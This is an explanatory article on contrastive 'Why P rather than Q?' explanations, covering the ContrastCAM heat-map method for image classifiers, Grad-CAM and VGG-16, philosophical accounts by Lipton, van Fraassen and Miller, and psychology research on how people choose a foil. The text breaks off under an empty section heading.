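# Contrastive explanations ("Why P rather than Q?") and the ContrastCAM method for image classifiers

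## Classifiers, heat maps and three kinds of question

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P, rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is a stated alternative. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Here, P is the class it predicted for a picture and Q is another class on the list. ContrastCAM is a method for answering such questions with a heat map, a colour overlay on the picture in which red marks the regions that mattered most.

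*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat beak. A trained network classifies the bird correctly. For the question "Why spoonbill?", an older heat-map method called Grad-CAM highlights the body. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the new method highlights the neck. A flamingo's body has much the same shape and colour, so it does little to distinguish the two birds, but a flamingo's neck is longer and bends into an S.

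AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, retell the spoonbill example with people asking the questions. For a child who asks "Why spoonbill?", the map highlights the head and body. An ornithologist already knows that flamingos share the body shape and colour, so she needs the contrastive question, "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?", and the map highlights the neck. When the foil is a fox, the map highlights the whole bird. AlRegib and Prabhushankar call these toy examples and concede that a person still has to recognise a flat beak or a pink round body in the highlighted area. Likewise, the map shows only where the neck is, and the ornithologist has to recognise that it is too short and too straight for a flamingo.

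### From pixels to probabilities

AlRegib and Prabhushankar made their maps with VGG-16, a convolutional network from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* by Simonyan and Zisserman (2014). It takes a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Most of its layers are convolutional: each one slides a set of small filters, 3 × 3 grids of adjustable weights, across its input. At every position the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the values under them, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. (That last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The results for filter *k* form a grid of numbers, its activation map:

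$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b^k + \sum_{c,u,v} W^k_{cuv}\, X_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

Here *X* is the layer's input, *W* contains the weights, and *b* is the constant. The index *c* runs over the input's channels, which are red, green and blue for the first layer and the previous layer's activation maps for later layers. The indices *u* and *v* together run over the nine positions in the filter. The activation map has high values where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture.

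Networks stack many of these layers so that each can combine the simpler patterns that the layers below it detect. Tomasi (2021), in *Losses, Back-Propagation, and Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses the example of a grandmother's face. No single template of the whole face would match it in every pose and light, but eyes, noses and wrinkles recur, and they consist of edges and corners.

Between groups of layers, VGG-16 also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which halves their width and height. It does this four times before the last convolutional layer, which therefore produces 512 activation maps (one per channel) of 14 × 14 cells. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the original picture, but by arithmetic like that in Tomasi's notes, each cell's value can depend on a square of 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the picture. A red cell over the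 neck therefore doesn't prove that only neck pixels affected its value.

After one more halving, three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the maps into 1,000 raw scores. There is one for each class in the ImageNet challenge, a public contest in classifying photographs. These raw scores are the logits. With $y_c$ for the logit of class *c*, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

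$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. For example, if a network with only three classes produced logits of 5 for spoonbill, 3 for flamingo and 0 for fox, the probabilities would be about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. P is the class with the largest logit, here spoonbill. Each probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of spoonbill can rise when the flamingo logit falls, even if the spoonbill logit stays the same.

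### Gradients, backpropagation and the loss

Grad-CAM and ContrastCAM both start from a gradient. Take any single number *s* that the network computes, such as the spoonbill logit, and any earlier grid of values *A*. The gradient of *s* with respect to *A* is the set of slopes $\partial s/\partial A_{ij}$, one per cell, and it predicts what small changes $\delta_{ij}$ in the cells would do to *s*:

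$$s(A+\delta) \approx s(A) + \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\delta_{ij}$$

A large positive slope means that a little more activation in that cell would raise the logit. Predictions based on the slope can be very inaccurate for large changes, such as removing a whole region.

Software obtains these slopes by backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus carried out one layer at a time. Tomasi (2022), in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes two passes. The forward pass runs the picture through the network and stores the output $x^{(l)}$ of each layer *l*. The backward pass starts at *s* and works back towards the picture, multiplying at each layer by that layer's own slopes:

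$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x^{(l-1)}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x^{(l)}}\,\frac{\partial x^{(l)}}{\partial x^{(l-1)}}$$

The main use of this machinery is training, where *s* has to be a measure of error. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class *c* on the picture's label:

$$L_c = -\log p_c$$

In the three-class example, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.13 if the label is spoonbill, 2.13 if it is flamingo, and 5.13 if it is fox. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

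Tomasi points out that counting wrong answers, though a more direct measure of error, is useless for training. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes which class scores highest, so the gradient of the predicted label is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. For the same reason, an explanation method can't backpropagate from the label "spoonbill" itself and has to use a smooth quantity behind it, such as a logit, a probability or a loss. Grad-CAM and ContrastCAM differ in which quantity they use. Both leave the network's weights unchanged and take gradients with respect to the activations for one image, so the backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer.

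### Grad-CAM

To explain the predicted class P, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) backpropagates the logit of that class alone, $y_P$, taken before the softmax, to the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. The choice of layer is a compromise, because deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers at the end lose the information about where things are in the picture. In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues add that the maps get progressively worse at earlier convolutional layers.

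In VGG-16 this gives 14 × 14 slopes for each of 512 channels. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over all positions to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^P = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y_P}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*Z* is the number of cells, here 196. The weight estimates how much channel *k* matters to the spoonbill logit, and in which direction. Averaging throws away the information about where in the grid the slopes were steep, so all the spatial detail in the finished map has to come from the activations. (Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking the maximum slope, which worked less well.)

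The next step multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and keeps only the positive totals:

$$M^P_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^P A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum puts heat where channels that favour spoonbill are active. The ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. For example, if two channels have weights 0.6 and −0.4, a cell where their activations are 2 and 1 scores 0.8 and stays in the map, while a cell where they are 0 and 3 scores −1.2 and drops to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features that raise the logit, and they expected the negative regions to belong mostly to other classes in the picture. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes covered more than the object and located it less well. Finally, bilinear interpolation smoothly stretches the 14 × 14 grid to the size of the picture.

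How closely such a map tracks the logit depends on the network. Some networks, including ResNets, average each final activation map to one number and compute the logit as a weighted sum of those averages. For these networks, Selvaraju and colleagues prove that $\alpha_k^P$ equals the network's own weight for the channel, up to a constant factor. Before the ReLU, the map therefore divides the logit exactly among the cells, leaving aside any added constant. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), could already handle these networks. VGG-16, by contrast, has three fully connected layers between the maps and the logits, so its $\alpha_k^P$ comes from a linear approximation around one image, which the averaging simplifies further.

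Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box round the largest connected region above 15% of the peak heat and comparing it with ImageNet's annotated boxes. With VGG-16, the class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of pictures, compared with 57.2% for CAM on a modified VGG-16 and 61.1% for a method based on pixel gradients. The network misclassified 30.4% of the pictures, so the box was right for about 62% of those it classified correctly, which is respectable for a network trained without boxes. But the test only measures whether the heat falls on the object. A spoonbill's body and neck are both part of the spoonbill, so a good score is little help in judging whether a map highlights what distinguishes a spoonbill from a flamingo.

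### Three questions about one picture

AlRegib and Prabhushankar distinguish three questions that a person can ask about a prediction, and they put all three to a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network labels "bullmastiff":

- "Why P?" asks which features in the picture go with the predicted class, and the Grad-CAM map highlights the dog's face.
- "What if not P?" asks what the network would have based its decision on if the evidence for P had been missing, and the map highlights the cat.
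- "Why P, rather than Q?" asks what separates the predicted class from a named foil, and with "boxer" as Q the ContrastCAM map highlights the bullmastiff's heavy jowls and also the cat.

Boxer is a plausible alternative for such a dog. Prabhushankar and colleagues had already tried the boxer question on a photograph of a dog and a cat from the Grad-CAM paper, which uses the dog to illustrate the class "boxer".

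Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced the "What if not P?" map, which they compute by flipping the sign of every gradient before the averaging step. This flips the sign of the weights and therefore of the total in every cell, so the map shows the negative totals that the ReLU removed from the ordinary Grad-CAM map. The method doesn't involve removing the dog from the picture and running the network again.

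AlRegib and Prabhushankar call all three kinds of answer "observed", because the network has already made its prediction and nobody manipulates the picture to test for causes. They describe the features in a "Why P?" map as correlations. They also make the more ambitious claim that an explanation is complete when it answers all three questions.

### Where ContrastCAM comes from

Mohit Prabhushankar, Gukyeong Kwon, Dogancan Temel and Ghassan AlRegib, all at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented the method in October 2020 at the IEEE International Conference on Image Processing (ICIP). Their paper has no special name for it and describes "contrastive explanations" as a plug-in for existing methods. The version built on Grad-CAM replaces the logit with a loss between P and Q. The 2022 article uses the name "Contrast-CAM", which AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) also write without the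 hyphen in a tutorial.

Not all earlier methods answer "Why spoonbill?", although Prabhushankar and colleagues claimed in their conference talk that they do. Their own paper discusses a 2019 method by Yash Goyal and colleagues that alters the picture, using material from a second picture, until the prediction changes from P to Q. ContrastCAM leaves the picture unchanged and needs only a trained network and a choice of Q.

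The 2020 paper lists nine pretrained networks for its recognition experiments: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, four sizes of ResNet and DenseNet-161. It shows results for VGG-16, as the Grad-CAM paper did. The evidence is a set of example maps, for the dog-and-cat photograph and for randomly selected pictures of cars, traffic signs and underground rock layers, plus a separate application to image quality. Prabhushankar and colleagues remark that one could rank networks by how good their explanations are, but they do not score the maps. They set out only to show that contrastive explanations are needed and descriptive.

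These networks are dated, and VGG-16 was already six years old in 2020. Its top-five error on ImageNet, the share of pictures whose true class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes, was 10.9% in Selvaraju and colleagues' tests. The winner of the 2017 ImageNet challenge, which pooled the predictions of several networks, reached 2.3%, according to Tomasi. All nine networks are also convolutional, and ContrastCAM uses the activation maps from the last convolutional layer. Transformer classifiers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, generally have no such layer, so applying ContrastCAM to one requires a substitute for those maps.

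## What counts as an answer to "Why P rather than Q?"

To judge whether highlighting a bird's neck in an image explains why a network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo, we need to know what such an answer must contain. Philosophers have debated this for decades, and computer scientists have since turned some of the philosophers' standards into formal definitions.

### Explanations without a foil

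The philosophers of contrast were reacting to an account of explanation that has no foil. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation of P as a deductive argument with P as its conclusion. The premises include at least one law of nature and usually a description of earlier conditions. The argument explains P by showing that P had to happen if the premises are true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "to do with laws").

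Deducing a fact doesn't always explain it. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the Cambridge philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a star that is moving away from us. Its speed explains the red-shift in its light. An astronomer can deduce the speed from the red-shift, but the red-shift doesn't explain the speed. Lipton concluded that explanations work by citing causes.

A deductive explanation can cite the right causes and still be unhelpful. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an owner who receives a complete deductive explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes it cites also keep the car running, so removing one may stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is much more likely to help the owner repair it.

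Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) has the best-known example, about the bank robber Willie Sutton. In Gijsbers's retelling in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2018), a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. Both questions have the same P, "Sutton robs banks", so deducing P from laws and conditions doesn't distinguish between them. Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is always a state of affairs together with "a definite space of alternatives to it".

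### Topic, contrast class and relevance

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen split a why-question into a topic P, a contrast class X (the alternatives under consideration, including P) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact can answer the question. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Miller (2021) notes in *Contrastive explanation* that such an answer presupposes that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true and relevant to the topic.

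In van Fraassen's example, somebody asks why Adam ate the apple. The question could mean at least three things:

- Why did Adam eat the apple, rather than throwing it away?
- Why did Adam eat the apple, rather than some other fruit?
- Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat the apple?

"Because he was hungry" may explain why Adam didn't throw the apple away, but it doesn't explain why he chose an apple over other fruit. For it to explain why Adam rather than Satan ate the apple, Satan must not have been hungry.

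For an image classifier, the contrast class could be all 1,000 labels or just spoonbill and flamingo, and a good answer for one needn't be good for the other. Van Fraassen leaves it to the context of the question to settle which facts are relevant. David Lewis and Lipton both proposed that the relevant facts are causes, but they disagreed about which ones.

### From Lewis to the Difference Condition

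Lewis (1986) says we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His example is his 1979 visit to Monash University in Melbourne. Monash had invited him, and this explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because the invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Lipton adds that Lewis's wish to go somewhere he had good friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had good friends in Oxford too, so the wish would also have helped to cause a trip there.

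Lipton thinks Lewis's condition is on the right track but too permissive. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still have caused his trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it would meet the condition. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

A natural repair is to require that no cause of the same *kind* would have led to Q, but this rules out too much. It correctly rules out the Monash invitation when both universities invite Lewis. But suppose Lewis only goes where he is invited, and only Monash invites him. The invitation is then a good explanation of why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The repaired condition still rules it out, because if he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been among the causes of that trip too.

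Lipton's solution is to compare what actually happened on each side. His Difference Condition, which Miller quotes from the 1990 article, requires a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of ...". So the Monash invitation explains Lewis's choice if Oxford sent no invitation, but not if Oxford sent one too.

The example philosophers use most often is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, and only Smith had syphilis, then his syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, contracted paresis, because it is a cause of his paresis and nothing corresponds to it in Jones's history. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, and nobody could have deduced Smith's illness from his infection, so a cause can explain why P rather than Q without being sufficient for P.

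If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Lewis's condition wrongly counts it as an explanation, since Smith's syphilis would not have been a cause of paresis in Jones.

Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind controlled experiments. If two cases share every plausible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that cause is present, we may infer that it produced the effect. Contrastive explanation uses the same comparison to explain an effect whose causes we may already know. Because the two cases share so much background, the difference between them is nearly sufficient for P. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap".

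Lipton acknowledges that he has no general definition of a "corresponding" event. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence is obviously irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) takes up the related puzzle of why a few absences explain things when indefinitely many others don't, and argues that an apparently trivial amendment to the Difference Condition solves it.

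Several differences may also exist at once, some favouring P and others favouring Q. This will be normal in a classifier with hundreds of channels.

The most serious gap for image classifiers is in cases with only one history. When a particle passes through a field and swerves rather than moving in a straight line, the field clearly made the difference, but there is no second particle whose history lacks a field. Similarly, when a network labels one photograph "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo", there is no flamingo photograph to compare it with. Lipton thought that the account needed a counterfactual component for such cases, a claim about how things would have been if Q had happened, but he didn't develop it. Miller's definitions, below, are one way to do so.

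### Does the foil change the question?

Dennis Temple (1988) held that "Why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary why-question about a compound fact, "P and not Q". We answer it by explaining why P happened and why Q didn't. The second part is trivial when P rules out Q.

Lipton has two replies. First, P often does not rule out Q. Smith's having paresis, for example, does not prevent Jones from having it too. Second, where P does rule out Q, Temple's view wrongly implies that all foils are interchangeable. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, which suits him, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who struggles in thin air, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. If it were enough to explain Johnson's win and note that there is only one winner, the altitude would explain both results or neither.

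Eric Barnes (1994), in *Why P rather than Q? The curiosities of fact and foil*, added that the question makes sense only if P and Q are possible outcomes of one kind of causal process. Smith's paresis and Jones's health meet this condition, since the same kind of medical history could have led to either. "Why did Smith contract paresis, rather than Lewis going to Oxford?" doesn't meet it, and no difference between the two histories would be a sensible answer. Any two labels on a classifier's list meet the condition because the same forward pass produces all the logits, but a label that isn't on the list does not.

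Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than P on its own, which would be impossible if explaining the contrast always required explaining P. In an example that Gijsbers discusses, Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all.

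John Carroll (1997) replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe and offers a counterexample. A man repeatedly stabs his own hand, and when a friend asks why, he answers that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. This may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

Christopher Hitchcock (1999) had a better defence of the idea that plain explanation comes first. He proposed that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking for granted that either P or Q happened. If we already know that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his taste in plays may be all we need to explain his choice. Gijsbers accepts that this proposal avoids the argument from *Jumpers*.

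A contrastive question can be easier or harder to answer than the plain question "Why P?", depending on how much the foil lets the explainer take for granted. Lipton notes that a typical deductive explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose will also explain why it rose rather than fell. It probably won't explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass, because it assumes that the glass stayed whole.

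This is also why Lipton thinks foils are useful. When we ask why P happened, we often want to know how the past would have been different if P hadn't happened, and there are usually too many possibilities. For example, Johnson could have lost the race in many ways, and naming Christie as the winner instead narrows them down.

When the foil comes from another actual case, we also hold fixed whatever the two cases share. If we ask why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, we hold fixed the lack of food reserves, and the drought explains the difference. If we ask why India had a famine when other drought-stricken countries didn't, we hold the drought fixed, and the lack of reserves explains the difference. Similarly, ImageNet has 999 classes other than "spoonbill" that a picture could have belonged to, and naming "flamingo" as the foil narrows them to one.

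Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two camps. He describes a contrastive explanation as a fragment of a full explanation that would answer every possible contrast about P. Nobody gives the full explanation, so every actual explanation covers a limited set of contrasts. He therefore sees no substantive disagreement left. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, likewise describes a view on which the dispute is merely linguistic, because people can agree on what explains what and still disagree about whether to call the plain question contrastive. Whether or not the dispute is merely linguistic, a heat map that is a good answer to "Why spoonbill?" may be a bad answer to "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?".

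### Miller's definitions

Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, turned the Difference Condition into mathematics. He used structural causal models, in which a set of functions computes each variable from others, so that one can override a variable and work out what would follow. His running example is a toy system that classifies pictures of small animals by five features:

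| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Any other combination gives the output "Unknown". Miller wants to explain the system's output, which the number of legs helps to cause. He stresses that a real animal is a spider because of its genes, not because it has eight legs.

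He starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of "actual cause". Roughly, a set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold: the variables really have those values and the outcome really occurs, the outcome would not have occurred if those variables had had other values while certain others stayed the same, and no smaller set meets the first two conditions. For the output "Bee", each of the five features is an actual cause, because changing any one of them gives "Unknown". A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

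For a contrast between fact φ and foil ψ, a cause is no longer a single event. It is a pair that assigns two sets of values to the same variables *X*:

$$\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$$

The pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

1. *X* = *x* is a partial cause of φ in the actual situation.
2. ψ is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, *X* = *y* is a partial cause of ψ.
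4. The values *x* and *y* differ for every variable in *X*.
5. No larger set of variables would also meet the conditions above.

Condition 4 is the difference Lipton requires, and condition 3 adds the hypothetical history missing from his account. If no situation in the model could produce ψ, condition 3 fails and there is no contrastive cause. Miller thinks this is the right result, because the proper reply to a question about an impossible foil is to say that it is impossible.

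Suppose that the system outputs "Bee" and someone asks why not "Fly". Miller's definition gives two pairs:

$$\langle \text{stinger: yes},\; \text{stinger: no}\rangle \qquad \langle \text{wings: 4},\; \text{wings: 2}\rangle$$

The six legs, five eyes and compound eyes are all causes of the output "Bee", but a fly has them too, so they don't explain why the output was "Bee" rather than "Fly". The example also illustrates Lipton's reply to Temple. Someone who has counted the animal's wings and knows nothing else about it can answer that it has four and a fly would have two. That answer is satisfactory without a complete account of either output.

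Changing one cited difference may not be enough to turn P into Q. If we remove only the stinger, the features match no row of the table and the output becomes "Unknown". Miller proves that changing all the compatible contrastive causes together does produce the foil, and here getting "Fly" requires both removing the stinger and changing the number of wings to two. A change can therefore destroy the evidence for P without creating any preference for Q, so an experiment that shows only a drop in P's score doesn't yet show anything about the contrast.

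For Miller, a contrastive *explanation* is a contrastive cause that also gives the person new information. He represents what the person knows as a set of situations that might be actual, and the explanation has to rule out some of them. For example, if a spider has lost a leg and the system outputs "Unknown" rather than "Spider", the explanation is that the picture shows seven legs and the system requires eight for "Spider". Someone who had already counted the legs would learn nothing from being told how many there are.

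Miller also proves that his definition is equivalent to taking partial explanations of the fact and of the foil and keeping the parts where they differ. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) generalises this into a modular scheme that can use other definitions of non-contrastive explanation. The paper acknowledges that the scheme gives non-contrastive explanation an elevated status, which supports Temple's side. But another of Miller's results fits Hitchcock's compromise equally well. Assuming that exactly one of P and Q must occur, an ordinary actual cause of P picks out exactly the P half of the contrastive cause.

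### One case or two

The bee and fly questions so far have concerned a single picture and an imagined foil. Miller distinguishes these from questions about two actual cases, such as why the system called this picture a bee but called yesterday's picture a fly. He calls the one-case version "counterfactual" and the two-case version "bi-factual", though both ask for contrastive explanations. With two actual cases, we don't need to construct a hypothetical situation for the foil, because we can look up the second picture's features. The Smith and Jones example follows this pattern, for which Lipton's condition is easiest to apply.

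Two-case questions arise in practice. Miller cites research in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. The two cases can also involve different systems, as when an update changes the output for the same picture. The answer may then be a change in the system rather than in the input. Two-case questions are addressed by image methods other than ContrastCAM, which addresses the one-case question.

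Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, build on Lipton in a different way, using logical formulas instead of causal models. For two actual cases *S* and *S′*, where *S* has property φ but not ψ and *S′* has ψ but not φ, their answer consists of three formulas. One, θ, is specific to *S*, another, θ′, is specific to *S′*, and the third, χ, is true of both:

$$S \models \theta \wedge \chi \models \varphi \wedge \neg\psi \qquad\qquad S' \models \theta' \wedge \chi \models \neg\varphi \wedge \psi$$

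The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees" and ∧ means "and". The combined length of the three formulas must be as short as possible, and if there is a tie, the shared part χ must be as long as possible.

Geibinger and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no facts, *p*, *q* and *r*. φ is the statement that exactly two are true, and ψ is the statement that exactly one is. In case *S*, only *p* and *q* are true, and in case *S′* only *p* is. The difference is that *q* is true in *S* and false in *S′*, and the shared context is that *p* is true and *r* is false. The difference is a valid answer only given that context, because *q* alone doesn't guarantee that exactly two facts are true. They also compare a cat with a dog. "Cannot fly" doesn't belong in the difference between them, but it may belong in the shared context because it separates both from crows.

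For one case with an imagined foil, Geibinger and colleagues leave *S′* unspecified and look for formulas θ′ and χ that would guarantee the foil. A variant looks for the smallest change to *S* that would guarantee it. The exact problems are computationally hard, and most computer scientists believe their class is harder than NP-complete problems. The prototype solves them for propositional formulas, which are very different from a photograph and a network like VGG-16.

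### When a shared feature counts unequally

Both formal accounts treat features as either the same or different. A network's scores are continuous, though, and a feature that both classes share may still contribute more to one class's score than to the other's. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs in which arguments support or attack one another with numerical strengths. In its example, an animal is classified as a zebra rather than a horse because it has stripes, and as a zebra rather than a tiger because it eats plants.

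They require a contrastive score to be *neutral*, meaning that a feature that influences P and Q equally must score zero. Subtracting a feature's influence on Q from its influence on P satisfies this. One of their measures of influence is how much a class's strength changes when we remove the feature.

In the zebra example, that measure gives strengths of 0.875 for "zebra" and 0.5 for "horse", a gap of 0.375. Without the stripes, both classes have a strength of 0.75 and the gap disappears, so stripes score 0.375. Without "herbivore", zebra falls to 0.75 and horse to 0.25, so the gap widens to 0.5 and "herbivore" scores −0.125. Zebras and horses both eat plants, but this fact raises the strength of "horse" more because the stripes already support "zebra". A shared feature scores zero only if it changes both strengths equally.

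### Three tests for an answer

These accounts differ in detail, but together they give three tests to apply to any proposed answer, including a heat map:

1. **The answer cites a difference.** It has to pair something about P with its counterpart for Q, as in "four wings instead of two". Heat on the spoonbill's neck gives a location for the P half of the pair, and the viewer has to supply the flamingo's half.
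2. **The difference is a cause of the output.** An ornithologist may identify a spoonbill by its flat beak, but the beak belongs in an explanation of the network's choice only if the network's scores depend on it. For a contrast, changing the feature should also change how P scores relative to Q, and not just lower the score of P.
3. **Features shared by P and Q drop out, so far as they count equally for both.** The pink body can be the hottest region in a map for "Why spoonbill?" and should fade in a map for "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?". If it stays hot, the method may have failed to isolate the contrast, or the network may treat that body as better evidence for one bird than for the other.

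## Choosing the question and the class to contrast with

These tests all assume that someone has already named Q, but people usually leave it out. They ask "Why spoonbill?" and expect the listener to work out which alternative they have in mind. With an ImageNet classifier, there are 999 possible alternatives. Psychologists have studied how people choose a foil, and their findings give some guidance on which class to use in a method like ContrastCAM.

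### Explanation as conversation

*What does it mean to be an agent?* summarizes the psychologist Frank Keil's (2006) view that explanations add to knowledge because one person offers them and another interprets them. Keil also stressed that most people know only fragments of how things work, that these fragments seldom fit together, and that people overlook contradictions between them until someone points them out. This is a problem for contrastive heat maps because viewers must supply the foil's half of the comparison themselves, and few people could describe a flamingo's neck, for example, well enough to do that.

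In Denis Hilton's 1990 conversational account, a person who asks why something happened is puzzled that it happened in this case but not in some contrasting case. To be relevant, the answer should resolve that puzzle. Hilton's *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991) uses contrast cases, counterfactual reasoning and the constraints of conversation to organise earlier theories of how people attribute causes.

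Which cause explains an event depends on what the event is compared with. A house fire and a candle flame both need oxygen. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down while others didn't, because they all had plenty of it. But a lack of oxygen does explain why a candle in a sealed jar goes out while another on the table stays lit.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, had earlier proposed that people look for an abnormal condition, one present in the puzzling case but absent from the normal case they compare it with. Older theories held that people weigh three kinds of information about someone's behaviour: whether other people do the same (consensus), whether the person does it only in response to this one thing (distinctiveness), and whether the person does it on other occasions (consistency). Hilton and Slugoski argued that all this information serves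 to supply contrast cases.

The first experiment showed that background knowledge affects how informative people find what they are told. For example, we learn little from hearing that most visitors to a supermarket buy something, because we already know that. The second examined how these differences affect which causes people pick.

Cheng and Novick (1991) evaluated the normality and conversational accounts and proposed a rival. On their view, the context of a question implies a "focal set" of events, and people treat a factor as a cause if the effect varies with it across that set. Oxygen doesn't vary among the houses in a street, so it is only an enabling condition there. The accounts disagree about why oxygen is left out of the explanation, but they all make the choice of cause depend on a comparison, so anyone producing an explanation has to choose the comparison first. Similarly, a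 pink body doesn't explain why a network classified an image as a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, because both birds have one.

### What happens when the foil changes

In her 1989 experiments, Ann McGill changed the foil but kept the event the same. In one, students explained a choice of college major, and the question stressed either the person who chose or the major they chose. McGill, and later Hilton and Hans-Peter Erb (1996), found that changing the contrast affects both the explanations people give and how they evaluate the explanations they receive.

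The foil can also come from the question's context. Seth Chin-Parker and Alexandra Bradner (2017) argued that people generate explanations by comparing what happened with a similar case where it didn't happen. To explain why cutting onions makes us cry, we compare onions with something like tomatoes, which we can cut without crying. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) summarises their experiments as showing that changing the background context changes the style of explanation people give. In related work from 2010, the styles were mechanistic explanations, which describe how something works, and teleological ones, which describe what it is for.

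Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon (2017) studied a task closer to image classification. When they asked people to explain why an item belonged to a category, the explanations implicitly contrasted that category with another, and that contrast affected how well people learned the categories and applied them later. So someone who asks only "Why spoonbill?" may still have a foil in mind.

*How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* reports an experiment on floating, which depends on both the object and the liquid. The share of answers that used a contrast as an explanation rose from 35.5% without a contrasting situation to 64.4% with one. Explanations citing a property such as density or weight fell from 46.1% to 18.5%, and those citing the relation between object and liquid fell from 32.9% to 19.2%. The experiment extended a contrast effect from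 the researchers' earlier work to a new physical setting, but it made participants choose between two options, which the researchers concede may have skewed the explanations.

McGill and Klein (1993) distinguished contrastive thinking from counterfactual thinking, another way people look for causes. People thinking contrastively compare the puzzling case with others and note what is distinctive about it, while people thinking counterfactually already have a candidate cause and ask whether the event would still have happened without it. Their two experiments suggest that people tend to think contrastively when nobody has identified a candidate, and that they may switch to counterfactual thinking when asked to evaluate a particular one.

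Mandel (2003) lists McGill and Klein's account among several in psychology on which counterfactuals can test whether a cause was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it. On that reading, a comparison with flamingos only suggests the neck as a candidate cause. To check it, we have to ask the counterfactual question of what the network would have predicted if the neck had been different, which means editing the picture and running the network again.

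### Guessing a foil that nobody stated

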